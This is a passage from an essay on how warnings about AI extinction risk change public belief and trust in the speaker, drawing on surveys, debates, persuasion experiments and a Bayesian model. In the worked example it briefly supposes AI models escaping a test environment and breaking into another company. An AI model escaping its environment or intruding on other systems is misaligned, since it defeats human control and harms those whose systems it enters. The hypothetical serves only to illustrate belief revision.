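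That makes the change sound larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the paper treats each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median answer rose by one range, the smallest possible increase, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

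The question also differed from a p(doom) in two ways. It covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and respondents had to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely without outside interference. A person who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 70% and still think that humanity will probably be fine.

The audience was not typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a blunt title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. The talk still raised the share of the audience who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%.

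About 180 people attended, so the 89 are roughly half the audience. Another 40 answered only the first survey. If the talk annoyed or bored some of them, the paper overstates the talk's effect on the audience.

The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a study lasting months, because little apart from the event could have changed people's minds in an hour. But a control group might have shown how much people's answers change when they fill in a form twice. The demand effect, the pressure to give the answers a speaker wants, is a bigger worry. The audience had just heard a speaker who wanted to alarm them, and then saw the same questions again. The answers were anonymous, which Kestin and Soares say reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it.

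They also point out that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, and they take this as a sign that these people really changed their minds. It's a weak sign, because someone who wanted to give the answer the speaker hoped for could just as easily report greater confidence.

### Newcomers and experts

People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it before, 60% chose a higher range after the event and nobody chose a lower one. Their answers rose by an average of 12 points, compared with 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 chose a lower range and none chose a higher one, but the group is too small to support any conclusion about experts.

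The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else. Most likely, people who had met the arguments before had already made up their minds about them. However, people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, which could explain part of the pattern. Those who had just learned a lot may have realized how little they knew beforehand and rated themselves as beginners, while those who had learned nothing new may have felt they already knew the subject well.

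Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides a partial test of what a single warning does to belief. The study surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. The first text was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. The second was from an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on technological dangers in general. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *Wired* article on preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction.

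After the reading, the experts were slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that the experts hold stable worldviews that a short text doesn't change. One camp sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

The study is too small to support much confidence in that. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers if the groups were roughly equal. Before the reading, the experts' ratings of whether people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on a five-point scale. With that much variation, two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss an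 effect the size of Hoes and Gilardi's quarter of a point. Field also emailed 1,090 people, and the one in ten who replied may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

The experts' comments are more informative than the averages. Many of the experts knew machine learning well but were new to the argument for doom. For instance, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will also tend to seek things that help it achieve that goal, such as its own survival. If people resist warnings only because they have heard them before, these experts should have been fairly easy to persuade, but some raised objections of their own. One objected to projecting trends into the future, comparing it to expecting transistors to shrink forever. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

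A member of the public who reads the same text may have no such objection ready. This would help explain why the newcomers at Harvard changed their views so much. If so, they may abandon their new opinion after talking to someone who raises an objection.

### Fearful and hopeful warnings

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger's summary of a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Roniger randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

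The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers chose the highest level of risk, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as that group to choose the lowest. The fearful article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

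The results were different when Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning can raise support for regulation, but only weak evidence that a hopeful article raises it more.

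The fearful article raised readers' perception of the risk the most, even though they found it less credible. In Roniger's analysis, the fear it caused raised perceived risk, and its lower credibility offset part of that increase. The hopeful article benefited from being more credible and from making readers think that regulation would work. These explanations are less certain than the basic comparison between articles, because the study randomly assigned which article people read, but not how frightened they felt or how credible they found it.

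Johanna Roniger acknowledged that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that its choice of statistical methods was untidy. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. Roniger found it hard to base solid recommendations on this study alone. Roniger also noted that Republicans see more risk from AI but are less willing to support its regulation, which is another case in which belief and willingness to act don't go together.

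Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction can build a public movement, and this finding doesn't refute them, because planning a conversation takes much less effort than joining a movement.

Researchers in other fields, including health, have studied fear for much longer. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, a modest effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. The messages worked better when they told people that they could do something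 about the danger, and when they asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a lasting habit. An earlier review, Witte and Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), found that people reacted most defensively, for example by denying the threat, when they felt strong fear but had little sense of what to do.

A smoker who fears cancer can quit, but no comparable step protects a person from a superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky propose an international treaty, which is far beyond any one reader's control. If the health findings carry over, extinction warnings would frighten people but give them little to do about the danger, which is the less effective combination. The findings may not carry over, because most people already accept that smoking is dangerous, while many still doubt that AI could kill everyone.

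Climate change is closer to AI in that the danger is global and disputed. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave people news articles about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. The dire version increased doubt that global warming was real among people who strongly believed that the world is just, though the samples were small. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, but other messages did more to increase belief and policy support. None of the eleven got people to do more of a task that funded tree planting.

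The kind of fear may matter too. In a survey of 418 people in Britain, those who felt fearful about climate change tended to support climate policies more, while those who felt dread tended to support them less. The survey can't show whether the feeling or the opinion came first. None of this evidence is about AI, but it makes chance seem a less likely explanation for Roniger's finding that the most frightening message isn't clearly the best at winning support for a policy.

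### When opponents answer

In all of these studies, people heard a warning without anyone arguing the other side at length. Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but Soares got to answer them, whereas outside a study a critic often speaks last.

The Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, held in public in Canada, was closer to that situation. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker gave an opening statement and a rebuttal, then a closing statement after about 40 minutes of open discussion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points away from the resolution and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Support fell from 67% to 64%, according to official figures that a reader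 copied under von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Karl von Wendt's own text gives 61% for the second vote, a figure from the end of the video that the official tally replaced.

The second vote is unreliable. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organizers asked people to vote later by email, and it's not known how many did. People who felt strongly were presumably more likely to reply, and that alone could account for a shift of 3 points.

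The debate votes show only the net change in opinion, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. They therefore don't support the statement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving them with 63.6%, almost exactly the official result. The side that starts with a majority has more people to lose, so its share can fall even when both sides are equally persuasive. Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they were open to changing their minds, and the totals are compatible with a good number of them having done so.

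The debate is therefore weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell won the argument. It's somewhat better evidence that a warning doesn't raise belief much when capable opponents answer it. Bengio and Tegmark, like Soares at Harvard, spoke to an audience that was already on their side, but there is no sign that they gained support. At Harvard, the share of people who put the danger at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. The gap between the two events doesn't measure the effect of rebuttal, because they differed in too many other ways, including the question, the year and the speakers.

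LeCun and Mitchell also gave different reasons for doubt. LeCun accepted that machines smarter than people were possible but said engineers would keep them under control. Mitchell thought such machines were far off, called the fears ungrounded speculation and said they took attention from AI's real harms. Von Wendt, who supports the warnings and admits to being heavily biased, suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage. Mitchell's arguments, such as that people have always feared new technology, were also easier to follow for people new to the subject.

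A proper test would randomly choose who hears a rebuttal. YouGov did this on a small scale by varying the wording of its pause question, and including the critics' reply made almost no difference. But that reply was only a sentence or two in a survey, and a live opponent can respond to whatever the audience found most convincing.

### How long the effect lasts

None of these researchers followed up with participants weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held for its participants, their average estimate would have settled at about 17%, roughly 3 points above where it began.

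YouGov's polls give a reason to expect a warning's effect to fade. Americans' concern about extinction from AI fell between April 2023 and late 2024, even though Hinton resigned and the Center for AI Safety released its statement during that time. Other events could also have affected concern, so the fall doesn't prove that each warning wore off. But if every warning had the same effect as Soares's talk and that effect lasted, concern should have risen.

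Repetition could also strengthen the effect of warnings. Even if one article does little, dozens over several years could make an idea familiar enough to take seriously. A single-session experiment can't detect that, so a long campaign could have a larger effect than the small ones found in these studies.

### Trust in the speaker

None of these studies measured whether the warning changed the audience's trust in the person who gave it, though three included related questions.

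| Study | People and comparison | Belief | What it asked about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, with control groups | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | nothing about a speaker |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500, before and after | mean chance of extinction up from 13.5% to 20.3% | trust in kinds of media |
| Kestin and Soares | 89, before and after | mean chance of extinction or disempowerment up from 50.5% to 56.9% | nothing |
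| Hou and colleagues | 97, before and after | inconclusive on loss of control | nothing |
| Field | 87 experts, four texts at random | no significant change | whether the text was convincing |
| Roniger | 1,200, with a control group | perceived risk up, most of all with fear | whether the article was credible |
| Munk Debates | debate audience, before and after | agreement down from 67% to 64% | nothing |

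Finding a text credible is different from trusting its author. A reader can think Russell is honest and well informed but find one of his arguments weak, or accept an article's facts but suspect the writer of self-interest. Georgiadis's participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, which may affect where a campaigner should publish but doesn't show what happens to the campaigner's own reputation.

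The Munk Debate shows how little people can learn from watching a debate about whether the public trusts a speaker. Von Wendt thought Mitchell's dismissiveness had probably hurt her reputation with the public. Someone replying to the post thought it had helped her, because most people take confidence as a good sign. Both were guessing from the same video, and the organizers had asked the audience only about the resolution.

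Kestin and Soares could have settled the matter for their own event by adding two questions to each form, about Soares's knowledge and honesty. The most interesting answers would have come from the people who lowered their estimates or did not change them. They may have thought Soares was sincere but mistaken, or they may have stopped listening to him.

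## Why an extreme claim can lower trust in the person who makes it

The experiments on AI warnings measured belief in the danger but not trust in the speaker. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how the two interact in persuasion, using topics such as sleep and prison sentences. They call the distance between what a message claims and what a listener already believes *message discrepancy*. An extinction warning is far more discrepant for someone who thinks of AI as a faster way to write emails than for someone who already expects a catastrophe.

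The further a claim is from what a listener believes, the more it can shift that belief, but only up to a point. Suppose a homeowner expects a repair to take two days. A builder who says three can raise that estimate by at most a day, while a builder who says ten may raise it to five or six. If a builder says two hundred, the homeowner will probably stop trusting him and look for another builder.

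Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, describes an explanation based on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when ideas conflict. Listeners who disagree with a speaker can relieve this discomfort by changing their own minds, changing the speaker's mind, finding people who agree with them, or deciding that the speaker isn't worth listening to. Researchers in the 1960s assumed that members of a mass audience could only give in or dismiss the speaker, because they couldn't talk to the speaker or to one another. Someone who reads an extinction warning on social media can reply to the speaker and talk to other readers, and may find many who think the warning is nonsense.

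### The classic experiments

The early results conflicted. In 1957 Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that people changed their opinions most when a message was moderately far from their own view, and little when it was very near or very far. In 1960 Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and found that the more the friend disagreed, the more the students changed their opinions.

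Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, argued that listeners' responses to a claim depend on the speaker's credibility. Listeners can't dismiss a perfectly credible speaker, so they would accept that speaker's position however far it is from their own. A speaker with no credibility would cause them no discomfort and wouldn't change their minds. Listeners would start to dismiss most speakers, who fall between these extremes, once a claim was far enough from their own views.

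One experiment independently varied the speaker's credibility and the distance between the message and the audience's own opinion. According to Nemecek, a highly credible speaker changed opinions significantly more at a moderate distance than at a small one, and not significantly less at a large distance than at a moderate one. A moderately credible speaker had the most influence at a moderate distance and less at a large one.

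Bochner and Insko suspected that earlier messages had not been extreme enough to show the point at which a credible speaker starts to lose influence. In their 1966 experiment, speakers recommended between zero and eight hours of sleep a night. The highly credible speaker's influence grew as the recommendations moved further from the audience's own views, then dropped sharply at the most extreme level. Nemecek takes this drop as a sign that even experts have a limit. That's plausible when an expert advises people never to sleep, but the drop was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

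These results suggest that Hinton or Bengio can make a stronger claim than an unknown campaigner before losing listeners' trust, but they don't show how much stronger. People know from experience that they can't live without sleep, but nobody has experience of a superintelligence.

Listeners also have to notice that a claim is extreme before it lowers their trust in the speaker. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people rated the credibility of a dialogue that contained accurate science, moderate pseudoscience or extreme pseudoscience, such as a claim about electromagnetic fields generated by muscles. The accurate version averaged 5.30 and the moderate one 3.73, but ratings of the extreme version did not differ significantly from those of the moderate one. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the researchers could easily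 have missed a real difference. If the result holds, people who know little about a subject may find two claims equally dubious even when an expert would consider one far more extreme. Some listeners may likewise react to "AI could kill millions" much as they do to "AI could kill everyone".

### Later tests

Earlier experiments on discrepancy, the distance between a message and the listener's own view, might have measured the effect of surprise instead, because a message far from the listener's view is usually also far from what the listener expected the speaker to say. Nemecek separated the two in an experiment with 183 students at a small liberal arts college, and discrepancy still had an effect of its own.

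People can disagree strongly with an AI warning without being surprised that the speaker gave it. Many people disagree with Yudkowsky, but nobody who knows his work is surprised to hear him predict extinction. The same prediction from a scientist at an AI company would be just as far from their views but much more surprising. Several studies that Nemecek reviews found that surprising messages persuade more. However, Wood and Eagly found that extremely surprising messages were somewhat less persuasive, and suggested that listeners start to doubt whether the speaker said or meant them.

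*Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change* (Huang, Fink and Cai, 2021) tested directly whether more extreme positions sway people more up to a point and then less. In the experiment, 448 people read about a fictitious bank robber and a guideline that recommended ten years in prison. They then learned that a judge had imposed 15, 30 or 50 years, and said what sentence they thought was right. Their answers rose and then fell as the judge's sentence got longer. The effect was small. The judge's sentence accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and half of the participants finished at ten years or fewer.

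Huang and colleagues compared four mathematical explanations. The one that did best treats a listener's final view as a weighted average of the old view and the message:

final view = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *wds*) / (*w*₀ + *wd*)

How far a message moves a listener depends on their first view, how firmly they hold it, the position the message takes, and the weight they give the message. That weight falls toward zero as the message's position seems further from their own. Speakers can therefore gain influence by asking for more, until the weight falls so fast that the larger request loses them influence.

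As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener starts at ten years with *w*₀ = 1, and *d* = *e*^(−0.05 × distance), where distance is the gap in years between the judge's sentence and the listener's view. The table gives the listener's final view for an ordinary judge, whose message has a weight of 1, and a highly credible judge, whose message has a weight of 5.

| Judge's sentence | Final view, ordinary judge | Final view, highly credible judge |
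|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 12.2 years | 14.0 years |
| 30 years | 15.4 years | 23.0 years |
| 50 years | 14.8 years | 26.1 years |

The ordinary judge does worse with 50 years than with 30, while the credible judge still gains. This is roughly the pattern Aronson and colleagues predicted.

In the real experiment, participants also rated the judge's credibility, trustworthiness and expertise, along with qualities of the decision such as its fairness. The further the judge's sentence was from the participant's own view, the lower the average of these ratings. That supports the idea that listeners discount the speaker, although the average mixes opinions of the judge with opinions of the decision. A 50-year sentence may also seem cruel rather than mistaken, a problem that doesn't arise with a prediction about AI.

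Only 15 of the 448 people moved away from the judge, ending up below their first answer, and they were no more common among those who read the 50-year sentence. In this experiment, an extreme claim reduced the speaker's influence but did not reverse it.

The exact equation is less certain. A rival explanation, in which people misperceive how extreme the message is, fitted the data almost as well. *Mathematical models of message discrepancy* offers another equation, in which belief change keeps growing as the message moves further from what people already believe, unless an extreme message also alters something else that helps persuasion. That other factor could well be trust in the speaker. If so, a campaigner whom people still trusted could make very strong claims without losing influence.

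Huang and colleagues also varied the longest prison sentence that participants thought any bank robber had received. When it was longer, people settled on longer sentences. In earlier work by Fink and colleagues, a moderate message persuaded people more when they had read an extreme one first. By the same logic, Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction could make Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% sound moderate, much as von Wendt thought Mitchell made LeCun look moderate at the Munk Debate. Yudkowsky would then lose credibility while Hinton benefited. Listeners might instead lump the two together and distrust both.

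Credible speakers may also lose some of their advantage when their audience is under stress. In *Opinion Change as a Function of Stress and Communicator Credibility*, Sigall and Helmreich found that credibility affected opinion change under low stress but made no significant difference under high stress. An extinction warning can itself cause stress, so some frightened listeners may pay little attention to who is giving it.

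### How a claim changes opinions of the speaker

In most of this research, the experimenter sets the speaker's credibility in advance. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a claim also changes the speaker's credibility. In one experiment, 131 people read about a speaker, such as a nurse called Michael, and rated the speaker's reliability from 0 to 10. They then learned the speaker's claim and rated the speaker again. Some claims were expected, such as that drinking plenty helps a bad cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a bad cough.

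An expected claim raised the speaker's reliability rating by 0.45 points on average, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. Nobody told the participants that the unexpected claims were false, so the speakers lost trust just because their claims seemed unlikely.

Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 different people. The gain from expected claims was about the same, at 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered reliability by only 0.2, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect. The drop may have been smaller because the claims seemed less odd the second time. In companion experiments, people from the first pool rated the unexpected claims 2.96 out of 10 for how convincing they were, and those from the second rated them 4.31. A claim that listeners find nearly as likely as not should do little harm to the speaker's credibility. But the second experiment was also smaller,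 so chance may explain the difference.

A third experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants overheard a speaker make one claim, then rated a second, unrelated claim by the same speaker. They rated the second claim 0.64 points out of 10 less convincing when the first had been unexpected than when it had been expected. This matters for anyone who warns of extinction and later wants people to listen to something else. The effect is small, though, and comes from brief stories about invented people, whereas Hinton has a Nobel Prize and decades of work behind him.

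### A worked example

Collins and colleagues based their predictions partly on a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. A simple version of the model shows how a warning can make a listener both more alarmed and less trusting of the speaker.

Suppose a speaker is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable speaker says that AI will cause human extinction only if it's true. An unreliable speaker says so half the time, whether or not it's true. Before hearing the warning, a listener assigns probability *r* to the speaker being reliable and *h* to AI causing extinction.

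The listener can hear the warning in two ways. The speaker may be reliable and the danger real, which has probability *rh*, or the speaker may be unreliable and happen to say it, which has probability (1 − *r*)/2. Bayes' rule then gives the listener's new opinions:

- Trust after the warning = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)/2)
- Belief after the warning = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/2) / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)/2)

Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a speaker is reliable and gives extinction a 5% chance. Suppose also that a reliable speaker warns of extinction only when the danger is real, while an unreliable one does so half the time regardless. The probability of hearing a warning is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.185. Reliable speakers account for 0.035 of this, so after a warning the listener's trust falls to 0.035/0.185, or about 19%. Unreliable speakers who happen to be right account for another 0.0075,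 so belief in the danger rises to 0.0425/0.185, or about 23%. The listener now thinks extinction is more than four times as likely as before, but also thinks the speaker is probably unreliable.

The table shows what happens to other listeners who start with 70% trust.

| Belief before | Belief after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 25% | 65% | 54% |
| 50% | 85% | 70% |
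| 80% | 96% | 79% |

A warning lowers a listener's trust in the speaker whenever the listener, before hearing it, thought the claim was less than 50% likely to be true, and raises it whenever they thought the claim was more likely than that. At exactly 50%, trust stays the same, because a reliable speaker and an unreliable one were equally likely to give the warning.

The model also reproduces the rise and fall from the discrepancy experiments. Belief increases by 4 percentage points for the listener who starts at 1%, 40 for the one at 25%, and 16 for the one at 80%. With initial trust at 70%, the increase is largest for a listener who starts at about 30%. With initial trust at 90%, it is largest for one who starts at about 19%, so a more trusted speaker raises belief most among more skeptical listeners.

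Roniger's experiment fits the same pattern, since the fearful article raised readers' sense of risk the most even though they found it less credible. The model also suggests that speakers can't use a friendly audience's reaction to judge how a warning will affect other people. Before Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was about 50%. A blunt warning would have reduced their trust in Soares very little, but it could greatly reduce the trust of people who start at 5%.

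daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, is an example of such a listener, though one blogger is no evidence of how common the reaction is. He used to consider himself part of the AI safety movement but came to see "AI will probably kill everyone" as an extraordinary claim with almost nothing behind it. Having rejected the claim, he looks for a flaw in the speakers, and suggests a bias toward bad news and a taste for fame. He still thinks they probably believe what they say. His trust in their judgment had fallen much further than his trust in their honesty.

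### How events change the cost

A speaker can avoid losing trust if something else has already made the danger plausible. Suppose the listener who gave extinction a 5% chance reads that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company, and raises the estimate to 25%. A warning after that lowers the listener's trust in the speaker from 70% to 54%, rather than to 19%. If events raise the estimate to 50%, the warning does not lower trust.

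In the model, the order of the warning and the event doesn't matter. If a warning has reduced trust in the speaker to 19%, and an independent source later provides evidence that would have raised the listener's belief in the claim from 5% to 50% by itself, trust returns to 70%. Someone who sounded absurd in 2023 could therefore sound sensible in 2026 while making the same claim. Real listeners may be less generous, because those who stopped following a speaker may never reconsider. If years pass without supporting evidence, trust may fall further.

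The evidence also has to seem independent of the speaker. If listeners learn about an incident only from the person giving the warning, they won't believe it happened unless they trust that person.

### What the model leaves out

This result depends heavily on the assumption that an unreliable speaker gives the warning half the time. More generally, the listener multiplies the odds that the speaker is reliable by *h*/*q*, where *q* is the chance that an unreliable speaker would give the warning. If an audience thinks an unreliable campaigner would always give it, then *q* is 1, and the warning lowers trust from 70% to 54% even for a listener who gives extinction a 50% chance. But if an unreliable speaker in a different position would give the warning only 5% of the time, a listener who gives extinction a 5% chance loses no trust at all. This is one reason a speaker's interests affect how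 people receive a warning.

A warning might also lower belief in the danger, which the simple model rules out, because people sometimes take a distrusted speaker's claim as evidence that it's false. When Collins and colleagues attributed claims to unreliable speakers, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, belief in the claims fell by 0.72 points out of 10 in one experiment and 1.73 in another. Someone who despises a technology executive might therefore become less worried after hearing that executive's warning.

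Differences in trust between groups can also split an audience. Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that two people can move further apart after receiving the same evidence just because they started with different opinions of its source, even if neither distorts the evidence to fit their beliefs. This could contribute to the growing gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction from AI, though the polls don't test it.

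The model also uses a single number for reliability, so it does not distinguish knowledge from honesty. In the model, a listener who concludes that Hinton is mistaken and one who concludes that he is lying both have lower trust, but they would react differently to a correction or an apology.

The most important limit on this argument is that many speakers don't assert that extinction will happen. Someone who gives it a 10% chance thinks it probably won't. The listener should judge them on whether a reliable expert would give that estimate, which is a much easier test to pass than whether extinction will happen. Suppose the listener thinks that 40% of reliable experts would say 10% or more, and that 60% of unreliable ones would. Trust in the speaker then falls from 70% to about 61%, compared with 19% after a flat prediction of extinction. The 40% and 60% are made up, but other reasonable figures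 would be unlikely to close the gap between those two results.

### Blunt or hedged warnings

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who fear extinction should say so plainly and often, especially if they work in policy. He says listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief leads them to treat it as shameful. He advises speakers to mention that Nobel laureates and heads of laboratories share the concern.

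Soares describes a dinner where he encouraged other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe people out, and that the process might start within three years. In the model's terms, the guests had badly underestimated *h*, so they held back to avoid a loss of trust that this listener would not have imposed.

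Soares also cites reactions to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. An endorsement is better evidence of trust than a poll answer, because endorsers attach their own reputations to the book. But the sample is small, and Soares admits that emails to famous strangers got few responses and that most elected officials declined to comment. The endorsers also had a full book of arguments to consider, while most of the public hears a sentence or two.

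The disagreement is clearest over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had asked for less. Soares believes politicians never understood it as a response to the risk of extinction. He argues that a request for annual reports would look "fishy" if people really thought everyone was going to die.

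Soares concedes that the episode fits both explanations. The book's endorsements later surprised the drafter enough to shift their sense of what Washington would accept, but they still weren't sure a bolder bill would have done better. A message that worked in 2025 might have failed two years earlier, when the public had seen less of what AI could do.

Listeners judge a claim partly by whether the speaker acts as if it were true, so a warning of a large danger seems insincere when it comes with a small request. This argument is stronger than the evidence from SB 1047 suggests. But it supports matching the request to the danger, and a speaker can do that while being honest about uncertainty, since even a 10% chance of extinction would justify much more than an annual report.

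Others in AI safety agree that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but think it's a mistake to present a belief as obvious to an audience that doesn't find it obvious. Even daveshap, who is hostile to most of the warnings, calls Hinton's position much more reasonable after Hinton rejected both certain doom and certain safety. Soares himself grants that seeming arrogant and overconfident can cause a backlash. By "courage" he means what people say, not their tone.

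A speaker can be open about extinction without claiming it is almost certain, which resolves part of the dispute. They can name extinction, put the chance at 10% and explain why even that is intolerable, as Hubinger roughly did in September 2026. Talking only about "serious risks" and leaving listeners to guess would have been evasive. The remaining disagreement is between speakers who are sincerely almost certain, like Yudkowsky and Soares, and people who think such confidence does harm even when it's sincere. The first group can't solve that problem by giving a lower number, because they would be saying something they don't believe.

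The persuasion experiments address only part of this dispute, because they varied how far a claim was from the listener's view but not how sure the speaker sounded. Their results suggest that the lower estimate of the risk would work better with most audiences, since a claim that there is a serious chance of extinction is much closer to public opinion than a claim that extinction is certain. In 2026 polls, far more Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity than agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone.

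Listeners may still take confidence as a sign of knowledge, as one of von Wendt's readers thought people did with Mitchell. Or they may instead admire a speaker who admits doubt, and trust the rest of the message more. Vague hedges are also risky, because listeners can interpret them however they like. Huang and colleagues suspected that people would reinterpret "a very long sentence" more freely than "50 years", though they tested only exact numbers. Similarly, a listener may think of spam when a speaker uses "serious risks" to mean extinction.

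Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving people the same argument for AI risk with different conclusions. One group would read that AI will kill everyone, another that the chance is 10%, and a third that experts disagree about the chance. Everyone would then rate the danger and, separately, the speaker's knowledge and honesty.

### How a 10% chance of extinction sounds

A hedged number can also cause more alarm than the speaker intended. Axios describes AI researchers as speaking "a probabilistic dialect" that most people find foreign. To people inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) sounds unremarkable because their colleagues' estimates vary so widely, and it is lower than Yudkowsky's. They also know that it's a personal judgment, which may change after a good argument.

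People outside the field compare a researcher's estimate of extinction risk with risks they already know. Regulators can estimate a drug's danger from trials, and airlines can count crashes, so a percentage sounds like a measurement. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone equals 800 million deaths on average. A listener who reacts with horror has understood the arithmetic, and the researcher may have grown too used to it.

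Listeners can still misread a 10% chance of extinction as a prediction that it will happen. If they remember "an AI scientist says we're all going to die", they will judge the scientist by the standard in the worked example, even though the scientist thought survival much more likely. Or they may find the 10% reassuring, since it leaves a 90% chance of survival.

Speakers can also lose trust when others repeat their warnings without the conditions attached. In a statement quoted by Axios, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, predicted a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence before alignment becomes more reliable, and added that most people could then die. He was confident that loss of control would follow, but he gave no probability that anyone will build superintelligence that early, and he described mass death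 only as a possibility. Someone who repeats this as "OpenAI board member expects AI to kill most people" turns a conditional warning into a forecast, and Christiano may lose trust for a claim he never made.

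## What happens when a speaker moves between extinction and smaller harms

Most people who warn about AI have done so many times, and not always about the same danger, so listeners can compare their warnings. Someone who hears the head of an AI company talk about lost jobs in May and catastrophe in September may conclude that the speaker exaggerates, has learned something new, or believed in both dangers all along. Each conclusion affects the speaker's credibility differently, whatever the listener thinks of the dangers.

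### Going up, coming down and giving a range

A speaker who warns of a smaller harm and later of extinction can seem to be raising the stakes because nobody reacted to the first warning. Listeners have good reason to infer exaggeration if the evidence hasn't changed and the speaker doesn't explain the difference. They have much less reason if the speaker names something new that would also worry a neutral expert. A speaker may also have feared extinction from the start but talked about jobs because that sounded more respectable. Listeners may then feel misled by the earlier warning, even though the later one isn't exaggerated.

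Moving from extinction to smaller harms looks worst when it follows a challenge. Suppose an interviewer asks how AI could possibly kill everyone, and the speaker answers by describing scams. The listener may infer that the speaker can't defend the larger claim. That inference is fair if the speaker offers the scams as an answer to the question, but not if the speaker has already answered it and is adding that scams matter too, or openly says they no longer expect extinction.

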